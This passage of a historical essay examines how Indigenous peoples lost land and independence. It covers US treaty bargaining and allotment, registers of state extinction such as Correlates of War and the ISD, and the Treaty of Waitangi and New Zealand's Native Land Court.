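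A more basic objection is that "trade" is a misleading name for many of the purchases. Kades places bluffs, threats and fraud on a continuum between free exchange and conquest. In his bargaining game, the two sides have ten units to share if they avoid a war. If the Americans are tough and the tribe gives way, the Americans get 9 and the tribe gets 1. If the tribe is tough and the Americans give way, the Americans get 3 and the tribe gets 7. If both are tough, they fight, and the Americans end with 2 and the tribe with nothing. Because so many splits would avoid a war, the stronger side stood to gain by frightening the weaker one before talks began.

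In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's (2020) model, from *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, settlers first choose how much violence to use, the Indigenous people then decide how hard to resist, and finally the settlers make an offer for the land. The settlers use violence because it lowers the price they will have to pay. The model also implies that a people who depend on settler goods are less likely to lose their land in open war, because a smaller offer will persuade them to leave. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a related idea against treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

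According to the London Review of Books, the historian Stuart Banner argues that the transfer of land was partly coerced and partly voluntary, in a mixture that changed over time. That seems right, and it means a signed treaty that names a price is weak evidence that a tribe agreed freely.

### How epidemics weakened the tribes' position

Epidemics in North America went on for generations, whereas the worked example treats the epidemic as a single step. Kades cites an estimate that the Indigenous population of New England fell from 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 in 1675. Smallpox reduced the Mohawk from about 8,100 to 2,000 in the 1630s. In 1793 American officials had to cancel talks with the tribes of the Wabash River, in what is now Indiana and Illinois, because smallpox had killed many of the chiefs they were to meet.

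Just by living nearby, settlers also made land less useful to the tribes living on it. They cleared forest, their cattle and pigs competed with deer for food, and they hunted heavily for skins. William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, wrote in 1801 that one white hunter destroyed more game than five Indian hunters. A tribe that could no longer feed itself from a forest had less reason to hold out for a good price.

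Many tribes survived with little land partly because so many of their members had died, and a larger population might have kept more. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that contact typically took away peoples' control but spared their lives. In New England, contact also led to many deaths, which made it much easier for the newcomers to take control from the survivors.

### When the terms got worse

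If bargaining power was shifting, the treaties should show it. In *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, Spirling (2012) digitised almost 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911, including treaties that the Senate never ratified and later agreements that were not formally treaties.

Spirling used a computer to measure how similar the documents were in wording. He then applied a statistical technique to find the main way they differed, without classifying any words in advance. A single dimension described the documents well. Using typical examples known to historians, Spirling identified this dimension as harshness, meaning how much land and how many resources a tribe had to give up.

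Treaty terms became clearly harsher in the 1820s. Spirling had set out to test the effect of a change in 1871, when Congress stopped the president from making treaties with tribes and gave the House of Representatives a say in future agreements. That change had little effect on the terms. In the summary *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, particular institutional arrangements make little difference to what the weaker side gets.

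The timing is plausible. The War of 1812 had ended the realistic prospect of a British alliance for the tribes east of the Mississippi, and the settler population was growing fast, from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Tribes were more likely to cede land once even a few settlers had reached a neighbouring county. The order of events also matches the model, since prices fell in the 1820s and battles outnumbered treaties only from the 1840s.

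The scale should be read with caution for two reasons. First, Catalano (2018), in *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground*, found that treaty drafters often copied wording and content from earlier treaties, so two documents can look alike simply because of copying. Second, a treaty's text records only what was promised. In 1851 and 1852 federal agents signed 18 treaties, fairly mild on paper, with more than 100 Californian peoples, who were to keep about 8.5 million acres. The Senate rejected all 18, and the peoples lost the land without compensation.

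Spirling's conclusion about institutions is also broader than his test supports. The 1871 reform changed who negotiated for the United States, at a time when tribes had little left to bargain with. The test does not show that written agreements were worthless to the tribes, and some of those agreements mattered a great deal 150 years later.

### From nations to wards

In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed the president to exchange tribal land in the East for land beyond the Mississippi. Georgia tried to take over Cherokee territory by extending its laws there, and the Cherokee went to the Supreme Court. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that tribes were "domestic dependent nations", not states or foreign nations. They governed their internal affairs but were under the protection of the United States, like a ward under a guardian.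 A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

The Cherokee lost that land despite the ruling. In 1835 a minority of Cherokee with no authority to speak for the nation signed a treaty giving up the land. The Senate ratified the treaty, and in 1838 the army marched most of the Cherokee west. Gold and good farmland had made the territory valuable. In Michigan, where fewer settlers wanted the land, only 651 of some 8,000 Indigenous people moved west, and thousands of the others still lived in Michigan in 1850.

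By 1871 few people in Washington still defended the idea that tribes were nations. *American Indian magazine's 1871* describes how Congress ended treaty-making with a rider to a spending bill, without a recorded vote and without consulting any tribal leader. Representative Aaron Sargent of California argued that tribes had become too small to treat as equals. Ely Parker, the federal Commissioner of Indian Affairs and himself a Seneca, had also called for an end to treaties, arguing that tribes lacked the power to enforce them. Congress promised to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress could break them.

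The largest later loss of land came through property law. The Dawes Act of 1887 authorized allotment, which allowed the government to divide a reservation into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and sell the remaining "surplus" land to settlers. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it and owed tax on it. Many owners soon lost their plots through sale, debt or unpaid taxes. New Zealand used a land court to turn Māori communal land into individual titles, with similar results.

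Tribes and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, the often-cited loss of 90 million acres, or 65%. About 60 million of those acres were surplus or otherwise ceded land, and most of the rest had belonged to individual allottees. Allotment also damaged self-government. It left many reservations a chequerboard of Native and non-Native plots under different laws, and officials in Washington dealt with individual owners instead of tribal councils.

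The Native population grew over nearly the same period in which Native people lost two thirds of their remaining land. The census counted about 248,000 Native Americans in 1890 and about 332,000 in 1930, though part of the rise came from changes in how enumerators counted. Someone who looked only at deaths in these decades would see the start of a recovery and miss the loss of land.

### Tribal government since 1934

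The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 stopped allotment, kept the remaining trust land in trust indefinitely and let the government buy land back for tribes. Tribes could also adopt written constitutions and elect councils, but the Secretary of the Interior had to approve the constitutions, and many of them gave the Secretary a veto over the council's decisions. Farrell and colleagues point out that tribes were rewarded for organising as corporations or state-like bureaucracies and penalised for refusing.

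The recovery was easy to reverse, and from 1953 Congress ended the federal status of more than 100 tribes and bands under a policy called termination. Many later won it back, including the Menominee of Wisconsin, whose status Congress voted to end in 1954 and restored in 1973. A 1975 law let tribes take over schools, clinics and other services that federal agencies had run for them. Anderson and Parker (2017), in *Lessons in Fiscal Federalism from American Indian Nations*, still describe reservation government since the nineteenth century as largely dictated from Washington.

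The federal government recognises more than 570 tribes. They can pass laws, run courts and police forces, collect taxes and decide who is a member. A 1978 Supreme Court ruling generally bars them from trying non-Natives for crimes, although Congress has made exceptions for domestic violence and some other offences. Congress can narrow any of these powers by ordinary legislation.

Recent Supreme Court decisions have both helped and hurt tribes. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) the Court held that the Creek reservation, promised by treaty in the 1830s, still existed because Congress had never abolished it. Oklahoma therefore could not prosecute Native people for serious crimes there. State courts applied the same reasoning to other tribes, and most of eastern Oklahoma, including much of Tulsa, turned out to be reservation land. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) the Court let states prosecute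 non-Natives for crimes against Native people on reservations, and it described reservations as part of the surrounding state, whereas *Worcester* had held that state law had no force in Cherokee territory. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) the Court upheld a law that helps keep Native children in Native families, while confirming that Congress has very broad power over tribes.

Through *McGirt*, the Creek Nation regained part of its authority over the area, but private owners, most of them non-Native, kept their titles. An account of who owns the land in Tulsa would therefore not show the change.

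The Navajo, by contrast, have the largest reservation in the country, roughly five times the size of the one in their 1868 treaty. By acreage, they did better after the treaty than almost any other tribe. But in the 1930s, while the reservation was still growing, federal officials decided that its sheep and goats were ruining the soil and had about half of them sold or killed, over the objections of many of the families who lived off them.

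## Registers of states: how many lost their independence

No archive covers land losses in Asia and Africa as thoroughly as the treaty records cover those in the United States. Political scientists have instead compiled registers of states, which give the year each state became independent and the year its independence ended. These registers are a crude measure of lost self-government, since a state is either listed in a given year or not, but they cover most of the world.

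### Why one register has 23 states and another about 219

The standard register of states, from the Correlates of War project, lists 23 for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. *Before Colonization* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2025) counts about 219. Nearly all of the difference comes from the rules for which states to include.

To enter the Correlates of War list before 1920, a state needed at least 500,000 people and had to host senior diplomats from both Britain and France. A review of *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books points out that this rule leaves South and Southeast Asia with no states, even though Europeans had spent years fighting, trading and signing treaties there. The rule is especially unhelpful for studying conquest, because it leaves out most of the states that Britain and France went on to conquer.

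Griffiths (2025) recalls in *Colonization* that he and Butcher first tried to build a better list from a book about the stamps of vanished nineteenth-century states. The result was the International System(s) Dataset (ISD). Its first version had 363 states (Griffiths and Butcher 2013, *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*), and the second has 482. To be included, a state must have at least 10,000 people, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors (Butcher and Griffiths 2020, *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*). A sultanate that neighbouring sultans treated as independent could therefore qualify even if it had no diplomatic contact with France.

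The first version dropped the diplomatic rule, set the population threshold at 100,000, and listed 134 states for 1816. The second version lowered the threshold to 10,000, and more thorough research also found states that the first had missed.

A narrow count of states can miss the loss altogether. *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation* (Papanikos 2026) counts 36 states in 1820 and 195 in 2020, a more than fivefold increase. By Butcher and Griffiths's count, there were more states in the 1820s than there are today, and most of those earlier states disappeared.

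### How far the number fell, and who ended the states

In the first version of the ISD, the number of states fell from 134 in 1816 to a low in 1912. The low was 51, according to study notes on Knowt, a website for students, which cite a later article that uses the same data. That is a fall of 62%. The wider count probably fell further, since it starts at about 219 and converges with the Correlates of War count around the First World War. If its low was near 51, the number of states fell by more than three quarters within a century. Griffiths says this "may be the largest state extinction event in history".

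The net fall understates the number of states that ended, because new ones kept forming. Griffiths and Butcher found a steady decline in South and Southeast Asia but a good deal of state-building in Africa. Ibadan, in what is now Nigeria, is listed from 1862 to 1893. The register has 482 entries in all, and there are about 195 states in the world today, so roughly 60% of the entries have ended. Some of these are repeats: Gianyar, a kingdom on Bali, has three entries because it lost and regained its independence.

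Not all of these states fell to European empires. The ISD sorts endings into colonisation by an overseas empire, conquest or annexation, voluntary unification, dissolution, partition by outside powers, and a residual category. The codebook also lists the 120 states that the second version added, with the date on which each one ended. Matching those dates to known events gives a rough breakdown:

| How the state ended | Of the 120 added states |
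|---|---|
| Taken over by a European overseas empire | nearly 70 |
| Conquered by a neighbour or broken up in local wars | about 30 |
| German and Italian states absorbed by larger ones | 17 |
| Māori polities merged into a united New Zealand | 4 |

So overseas empires account for a little under 60% of this group, though sorting the cases involves judgement. For example, the kingdom of Kong, in West Africa, leaves the register in January 1889, when its rulers accepted French protection, but the army of Samori Touré, an African empire-builder, destroyed its capital in 1897. The 120 are also mostly small states, so the share for all 482 could differ.

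Each state that leaves the register counts as one state death, but the events can be very different. Nine German states leave the register on 18 August 1866, when they allied with Prussia in what became the North German Confederation, though most kept their own princes and laws. The Benin Empire ended in February 1897, when a British force burned and looted its capital and then exiled its king.

### Whether strength kept states alive

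In *State Death in the International System*, the first systematic study of why states die, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal also found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival.

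Another set of student notes, Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, gives figures from the article. Of 202 states, 50 died, 35 of them violently. In any given year a buffer state was about 2.4 times as likely to die violently as a non-buffer, and after 1945 the risk was about 6% of its earlier level.

The finding about power is hard to reconcile with colonial history, in which weaker states usually lost. But Fazal took the sample from the Correlates of War list, which before 1920 includes only states that had full diplomatic relations with Britain and France. That requirement excluded most of the weakest states. The share of states that died is also much lower in this sample, at 25% compared with roughly 60% of ISD entries.

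*How States Die* (Lemke 2025) widens the sample to any state-like body that controls a populated territory, recognised or not, and still finds that strength is unrelated to state death. The wider sample makes this better evidence, but the definition of death is also broader. It covers Somalia's collapse in 1991 and the dismantling of the Iraqi state in 2003, and Gleditsch notes in a review of the book that it also includes cases in which rebels who hold territory replace a government. Because the study pools such cases with colonial conquests, it provides little evidence about conquests in which one side had Maxim guns and the other had muskets.

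### Peoples who outlived their states

In most of Asia and Africa, populations survived the loss of independence. India's grew from about 250 million in 1881 to nearly 390 million in 1941, even though famines under British rule killed many millions. When Dutch troops marched on Badung, in southern Bali, in 1906, the ruler and hundreds of followers walked into their gunfire or killed themselves. The kingdom ended, but more than four million people live on Bali today, and most still practise Balinese Hinduism.

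There were terrible exceptions. Between 1904 and 1908, German forces killed a large part of the Herero people in South West Africa (now Namibia), by many estimates more than half. Millions may have died in the Congo under King Leopold of Belgium. The ISD records only whether a state died violently, so the data don't distinguish a skirmish from a massacre.

The starting date also makes the record look milder. By 1816 the Aztec and Inca states had been gone for more than two centuries, and epidemics had killed much of their population. Most Africans and Asians had long lived with the diseases that Europeans carried. Some of the survival in this register therefore comes from shared immunity and is weak evidence of how conquerors treat people.

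### Protectorates and indirect rule

Many of the states that left the register continued to govern. Under a protectorate, a ruler gives up foreign policy, and usually the right to make war, but keeps a throne and some power at home. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, so a protectorate counts as dead from the day its ruler signs the agreement.

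The ISD stops listing Jaisalmer, a desert kingdom in Rajasthan, in 1818, when the kingdom made a treaty with the British East India Company. Its rulers still collected taxes and ran courts until shortly after India became independent in 1947. By then several hundred such princely states covered about two fifths of India and held nearly a quarter of its people. The ISD stops listing Tonga in 1900, when Britain took charge of its foreign affairs. Tonga became fully independent again in 1970, having kept its monarchy, parliament and nearly all of its land throughout.

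Indirect rule applied the same idea inside a colony. In northern Nigeria the British defeated the Muslim emirs but left most of them, or their relatives, in office to collect taxes and judge cases, because this was much cheaper than sending British officials. The British could remove an emir who displeased them. In the southeast, where many Igbo communities had no chiefs, the British appointed some. Both regions now had local rulers who answered to a foreign government.

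Most of the states in the register had ruled indirectly. Griffiths describes systems of vassalage in which local leaders kept much of their autonomy, borders were fuzzy and a ruler might have obligations to more than one overlord. A vassal who switched from paying one distant king to paying another might not have noticed much difference at first. But poor transport had limited what the old overlords could do, and colonial governments built railways and telegraph lines, so the same formal arrangement could leave a vassal with much less freedom in 1910 than in 1820. In Bengal, the East India Company went further and took over the government from within while a local ruler still held the title.

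*When Strength Becomes Weakness*, a study of 109 countries outside Europe, argues that keeping native rulers alongside colonial authorities left weaker states behind after the empires ended. Countries with a longer precolonial history of statehood have had more civil conflict. *A Precolonial Paradox* (Wilfahrt 2025) finds this only for African states whose monarchs had concentrated power in their own hands. Areas where monarchs had to bargain with local elites have less conflict today than areas that had no state.

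### Japan, Siam and Ethiopia

Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and Ethiopia all kept their independence through the height of European expansion, but each lost some territory or authority. Treaties signed in the 1850s limited the import duties that Japan and Siam could charge and exempted many foreigners from local courts. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. Siam gave up its claims to Laos, Cambodia and several Malay states. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, but Italy kept Eritrea on the coast and later occupied the whole country from 1936 to 1941.

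Historians have offered several explanations for why these three survived.

**Existing state capacity.** Japan already had effective tax collection and widespread literacy. According to the Asian Review of Books, East Asian states were centralised and had clear borders, unlike most other states outside Europe. But Korea, which was centralised, lost its independence to Japan, and Vietnam, which was too, lost its independence to France. Siam and Ethiopia were much less centralised, and their monarchs depended on provincial lords.

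**Rapid adoption of foreign methods.** Japan introduced conscription in 1873 and had beaten China and Russia by 1905. Siam replaced hereditary provincial lords with salaried officials, and Ethiopia bought large numbers of European rifles. Egypt built a modern army, railways and a canal, but it borrowed so heavily that it went bankrupt in 1876, and Britain occupied it in 1882. Madagascar's government hired British officers to train its army and still fell to France in 1895. Reform may well have been necessary, but it did not guarantee independence, and it could leave a state indebted to foreign creditors.

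**Rivalry between empires.** Siam survived as a buffer state between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river basin without the other's consent. Fazal's *State Death* finds that buffer states are more likely to die, but it allows for rare exceptions when something limits the neighbours' resources or incentives, and here the two rivals bound themselves by agreement.

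**Terrain and distance.** Ethiopia's highlands made it hard to supply an invading army, and Japan was about as far from Europe by sea as a country could be. But highlands did not protect Madagascar's rulers, or Ethiopia in 1936, when Italy had aircraft and poison gas.

Three surviving states are too few to test four explanations against each other, and the explanations interact. Ethiopia's rifles, for example, counted for more because the Italians had to fight in mountains. A larger statistical comparison helps a little. In *Who Was Colonized and When?*, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) compared countries outside Europe and found that European powers were less likely to colonise those with longer histories of agriculture and statehood and more advanced technology in 1500, and tended to colonise them later when they did. Distance from Europe also gave some protection.

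That supports the view that state capacity tended to protect independence, but India and Java came under European rule despite their long histories of statehood. The comparison also uses modern countries as its units, so it treats India as a single case, although dozens of states there lost their independence at different times and in different ways. Early agriculture, statehood and technology also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

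All three survivors also conquered other states. Siam destroyed the kingdom of Vientiane in the late 1820s, Ethiopia absorbed Gera, Gomma and Gumma later in the century, and Japan annexed Korea in 1910. A state that learned to resist the newcomers could use the same knowledge against its neighbours.

### States that came back

Some states that lost their independence later regained it, though in 1912 the loss could reasonably have been called permanent. *The State of Secession in International Politics* (E-International Relations, 2016) counts 131 states formed since 1945. Some of these, such as Korea and Cambodia, had been independent before colonial rule, but many were new.

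The new governments mostly inherited colonial borders. Under international practice, the top-level units of overseas empires could become independent, however arbitrarily the colonisers had drawn them, but the smaller peoples inside them generally could not. When Nigeria became a state in 1960, Ibadan, Ijebu and the Benin Empire remained part of it. (The modern Republic of Benin is elsewhere, in the former French colony of Dahomey.) Of the 120 states in the codebook's list, only Fiji, Tonga and New Zealand are sovereign today. Some monarchies survive without sovereignty, including Sanwi in Côte d'Ivoire, which Wilfahrt found missing from several datasets. Uganda restored the kingdoms of Toro and Bunyoro in 1993 as cultural institutions with no power to govern.

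Whether the earlier inhabitants regained control depended largely on whether they were still the majority. In Canada, Australia and New Zealand, self-government went to the settlers and their descendants. Hawaii had treaties with the major powers, but American residents overthrew its queen in 1893. By the time it became a US state in 1959, Native Hawaiians were a small minority. In Algeria, the European settlers numbered about a million but were only around a tenth of the population. The country became independent in 1962 after a long war, and most of the settlers left.

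Colonised peoples regained their states without having to match their rulers' strength. They organised strikes, parties and rebellions that made the colonies expensive to hold, while two world wars weakened the empires. *Secession and the invisible hand of the international system* (2014) adds that nuclear deterrence, a growing world economy and a norm against seizing territory all reduced the value of holding land. Fazal attributes the norm mainly to the United States and warns that violent state death could return if American power or preferences change.

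The loss of independence was therefore not permanent in most colonies of rule, where foreign control often lasted between 50 and 150 years. It has been closer to permanent in the settler colonies, at least so far. For the many small states absorbed into larger ones, the answer depends on whether citizens of the larger state have recovered what the smaller one lost. Nigerians disagree, for example, about whether a Yoruba citizen of Nigeria has recovered what the kingdom of Ijebu lost.

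### Peoples who never enter the register

Registers of state deaths leave out peoples who had no state. The Brazilian peoples in the earlier population counts had a median of 245 members at contact, far below even the ISD's lower threshold, so hundreds of such peoples could disappear without changing the register.

Population size is only part of the problem. In the 1830s the Cherokee had more than 16,000 people east of the Mississippi, a written constitution and treaties with the United States. They were too few for the first version of the ISD, and they are still missing from the second, which added 120 states. Those 120 include four Māori polities, with an end date of October 1835, when a group of chiefs declared New Zealand independent. But many Māori communities went on governing themselves for decades after that.

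Wilfahrt's atlas of nineteenth-century sub-Saharan Africa lists 248 states and sets no population threshold. To count as a state, a society needed a durable elite, the power to extract taxes or tribute, and an administration that could organise cooperation across its territory. The Nanumba of northern Ghana fall just short, partly because their three most powerful chiefs failed to act together when German troops arrived. The data may therefore omit the conquest of peoples who were too divided to resist it, because the same division can keep them from counting as states.

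The same gap affects all of Australia. Hundreds of Aboriginal peoples governed themselves there before British settlement, but none of them is in the Correlates of War list or either version of the ISD. Australia first appears in the twentieth century, as a new state.

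## Two case histories: Māori land and the government of Bengal

A register of states gives a single year for the end of each state, but power usually changed hands over decades. New Zealand and Bengal are two well-documented examples. In New Zealand, British settlers wanted land and soon outnumbered Māori. In Bengal, the East India Company, a private London trading company, wanted taxes and textiles. A few hundred of its officials came to govern some 20 to 30 million people, which is why the Company sometimes comes up in discussions of AI firms. It took control of Bengal well before 1816, when the broadest register begins, so the count of states lost to colonial rule leaves Bengal out.

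### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

Māori descend from Polynesian voyagers who reached New Zealand in about the thirteenth century. They lived in hapū, or clans, and related hapū made up an iwi, or tribe. In 1840 there were roughly 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans. Māori had owned European muskets for decades, and perhaps 20,000 people had died in wars that tribes fought with them. In 1835 a group of northern chiefs had declared independence. The *November 2014 Māori Law Review* (2014) describes their declaration as affirming that the hapū and their chiefs still held authority, which in practice they did.

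Britain sent a naval officer, William Hobson, to acquire sovereignty by treaty. According to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, Hobson and his secretary wrote the first draft in English, and a missionary and his son translated the final version into Māori overnight. Chiefs began signing at Waitangi on 6 February 1840, and officials then took copies around the country. More than 500 chiefs signed the Māori text and only about 40 signed the English one, according to 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024).

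The two texts differ most on who would govern. In the English text the chiefs ceded "sovereignty" to the Queen, while in the Māori text they gave the British kāwanatanga, which the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* translates as the right of governance. The Māori text also promised the chiefs tino rangatiratanga, the full exercise of chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasures. The Tribunal's *Translation of the te reo Māori text* argues in its notes that the signatories had no experience from which to understand government as sovereignty, and would have taken the promise of chieftainship to mean complete control according to their own customs. A chief could reasonably have signed believing that a governor would keep the British settlers in order while the chief went on governing his own people.

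Te Papa, the national museum, notes that William Colenso, a missionary who attended the signing, feared at the time that the chiefs did not understand the agreement. The English text also gave the Crown (the British government, and later New Zealand's) the first right to buy any land that Māori wished to sell. The Māori text may not have made clear that nobody else could buy, according to NZHistory, a government history website.

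Several powerful chiefs, including Te Wherowhero of Waikato, refused to sign the treaty. Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country in May 1840 anyway, while copies were still being taken round for signing. He had fewer than a hundred soldiers, so the proclamation changed very little for most Māori.

The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission of inquiry set up in 1975, concluded in 2014 that the northern chiefs who signed the treaty in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. In practice, the courts and the Tribunal accept that the Crown may govern, provided it protects Māori interests. Many Māori do not accept this, according to Morrison and Huygens's *The significance of the Treaty of Waitangi*. On either view, the chiefs agreed to something, but to much less than the Crown then claimed.

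### Land sales to the Crown

For most of the next 25 years only the Crown could lawfully buy Māori land. The United States had a similar rule, and Kades's argument that it kept prices low applies here too. In 1848 the tribe Ngāi Tahu sold more than 13 million acres of the South Island for £2,000, on the promise of reserves, schools and hospitals. The reserves were tiny, and the government provided the schools and hospitals decades later or not at all. Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*, a guide for Māori landowners, estimates that the Crown bought two thirds of the country in this way. The Crown resold much of the land to settlers, often at a large profit.

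Buyers and sellers did not always understand a sale in the same way. An observer of sales around Cook Strait in 1839 thought the sellers were only giving permission to use a district, according to *Māori concepts*, an entry in Te Ara, the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia. Māori would have been familiar with such permission, which could lapse.

Māori also had reasons to sell, since settlers brought tools, trade and a market for crops. In 1840 the hapū Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei invited Hobson to build a capital, which became Auckland, on its land, partly for protection against rival tribes. One of its leaders has told the NZ Herald that by 1860 Ngāti Whātua had only a 700-acre block left at Ōrākei.

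### War and confiscation

By 1858 there were about 59,000 settlers and 56,000 Māori. That year, tribes from the central North Island made Te Wherowhero their king, hoping that a single authority could stop land sales. War broke out in Taranaki in 1860, after the government accepted an offer of land from a minor chief over the objections of a more senior one. In 1863 Governor George Grey invaded the Waikato, where the King movement was strongest, and at the peak of the fighting he had more than 10,000 troops. Many were British regulars, and taxpayers in Britain paid much of the cost. This resembles the American frontier model, in which war becomes attractive to settlers once someone else pays for it. Some Māori tribes fought for the government, often because of older quarrels with its opponents.

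The New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863 allowed the government to confiscate land in districts where it judged that many people were in rebellion. The government took more than 3 million acres, some of them from people who had not fought. It later returned or paid for about half, but often gave the land back to individuals instead of the hapū that had held it.

The King movement still had a territory of its own after this defeat. Its supporters withdrew south to an area still called the King Country and kept most Europeans out until the early 1880s. The government got access by negotiating for a railway, and the land court then began to operate there.

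### How the land court turned shared land into saleable shares

Hapū held land in common, and several groups might use the same place in different seasons. Laws passed in 1862 and 1865 set up the Native Land Court to replace these customary rights with written titles, and ended the Crown's monopoly on buying Māori land. Settlers could then buy directly from anyone whose name was on a title.

Any one "interested" Māori could start the process by applying for a hearing, and speculators often persuaded individuals to sell before the other owners knew of it, according to Te Ara's *Native Lands Acts 1862 and 1865*. The rest of the hapū then had to defend its rights in court, often far from home. It also had to pay for a survey, which often cost 20% or more of the land's value, according to Te Ara's *Māori Land Court*. Hearings could last for months, and families ran up debts for food, lodging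 and lawyers. The chief Renata Kawepo won a series of cases against speculators but then had to sell much of the land to pay the costs.

The rules on who could be named as an owner did further damage. Under the 1865 Act a title could list at most ten owners. Larger blocks could in theory go in the tribe's name, but Te Ara's *Native Lands Act 1865* reports that this apparently never happened. By mid-1872 the court had issued titles to more than 2 million hectares (5 million acres). In 1873 Parliament required titles to list every owner, which protected people from being left off but let buyers acquire land one share at a time.

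Suppose 200 people hold 5,000 acres worth £1 an acre. One of them owes money to a storekeeper and applies for a hearing. The survey costs £1,000 and attending court costs £500, both on credit. Under the 1865 rule, ten people become the legal owners and the other 190 have no legally enforceable claim. The ten must sell 1,500 acres to pay the costs of proving ownership.

Under the 1873 rule, all 200 owners go on the title, each with a share equal to 25 acres. No share corresponds to a particular piece of ground, so an owner can't easily farm a share or borrow against it, but can sell it. A land agent buys 80 shares one by one and asks the court to mark off his 2,000 acres. This requires another survey and hearing, and brings new debts for the 120 owners who refused to sell.

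Someone who sells a share keeps the whole price, while much of the harm falls on relatives who can no longer use the land together. Anyone who expects others to sell also has a reason to sell first. The hapū could therefore lose its land through voluntary sales, even if most members would have voted to keep it.

Te Ara's account accepts that many Māori were willing to sell, and some went to court because they wanted a secure title that would settle an old dispute. But Māori called the court te kōti tango whenua, "the land-taking court". The court's official history, the Ministry of Justice's *He Pou Herenga Tangata, He Pou Herenga Whenua, He Pou Whare Kōrero*, acknowledges its part in transferring millions of acres out of Māori ownership.

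Ōrākei shows how weak a promise to keep land together could be. Ngāti Whātua's chief wanted the last 700 acres to stay in tribal ownership forever. In 1869 the court recognised the hapū's claim but put the land in the names of 13 people. Later laws allowed the land to be divided among individuals, and the Crown bought most of their shares. In the early 1950s the government evicted the remaining families and burned their homes, leaving the hapū with a quarter-acre cemetery.

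### Land and population from 1840 to 2025

The following figures combine censuses with estimates, so the early ones are approximate.

| Date | Māori population | Māori share of population | Land in Māori ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 80,000 | 98% | Nearly all |
| About 1860 | 56,000 | 49% | 80% of the North Island, little of the South |
| 1890s | 42,000 | 6% | Under 40% of the North Island |
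| About 1920 | 57,000 | 4–5% | 8% of the country |
| Late 1930s | 82,000 | 5% | 5% of the country |
| 2025 | 932,300 | 17.5% | 5% of the country |

According to Te Ao Māori News' *Maori Land Court turns 159* (2024), Māori ownership of the North Island fell from 80% to 40% in the twenty years after 1860, though other histories put the drop to 40% closer to 1890. This was a loss of about 11 million acres. The article attributes 8 million of these to the land court and related laws, and the confiscations would account for much of the rest.

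Māori numbers fell by nearly half between 1840 and 1896, mostly because of introduced diseases, which poverty and the loss of land made worse. Māori therefore suffered far more than a loss of control. But they became a minority so quickly mainly because the settler population grew so fast. Even if the Māori population had stayed at 80,000, it would have been only a tenth of the country's population in 1896, when there were about 700,000 settlers and their descendants.

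The Māori population then recovered, almost doubling between 1896 and 1936, while Māori landholdings kept shrinking. McAloon, in *Land ownership*, puts them at 3.5 million acres in 1939, and the area under Māori title today is about the same.

The 2025 population figure comes from Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026) and counts everyone who identifies as Māori, including people who also give another ethnicity. The 1896 census classified people by ancestry and way of life, so part of the growth since then comes from the change in definition. The other 82.5% of the population includes many people of Asian and Pacific descent, so not all of them are descendants of the settlers.

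### Treaty settlements, the language and the disputes of 2024 to 2026

Since 1985 the Tribunal has been able to investigate Crown actions back to 1840. Its findings are mostly recommendations, and the tribes negotiate settlements with the government. The Lawyer Mag's *Crown, Ngāti Hāua settlement legislation passes final reading* reports that after nine years of talks, Ngāti Hāua received 64 culturally significant sites, NZ$19 million and a formal acknowledgement of the Crown's breaches. Ngāti Whātua recovered part of Ōrākei after occupying the land for 506 days in 1977 and 1978. But settlements generally return a small fraction of what a tribe lost. Since 1993 the Tribunal has also been unable, with narrow exceptions, to recommend the return of private land, and most of the lost land is now private.

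In 1982 Māori communities began setting up preschools that teach entirely in Māori, and schools followed. Māori became an official language in 1987. The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape* (2026) connects these schools with a group of younger politicians who expect government to make room for Māori language and ways of thinking.

The Treaty's place in law has become a major political dispute since a conservative coalition took office in 2023. One of its parties, ACT, introduced a bill to redefine the Treaty's principles. In 2024 an estimated 42,000 people marched on Parliament in protest, and the bill failed the following year. In April 2025 Parliament repealed the section of the child welfare law that bound the responsible ministry to the Treaty's principles, according to RNZ's *Bill unbinding Treaty principles, Oranga Tamariki passes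 final reading* (2025).

In February 2026 the Cabinet decided on a wider change. It would amend 19 Acts so that none required officials to do more than "take into account" the Treaty's principles, as the Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty* sets out. Some of the Acts had required officials to "give effect" to the principles, which means acting on them. Officials who must only take the principles into account can consider them and then decide otherwise. The government argues, in the National Party's *Ensuring Treaty references are consistent* (2026), that Parliament had used many different phrases over the years and that the law should be predictable.

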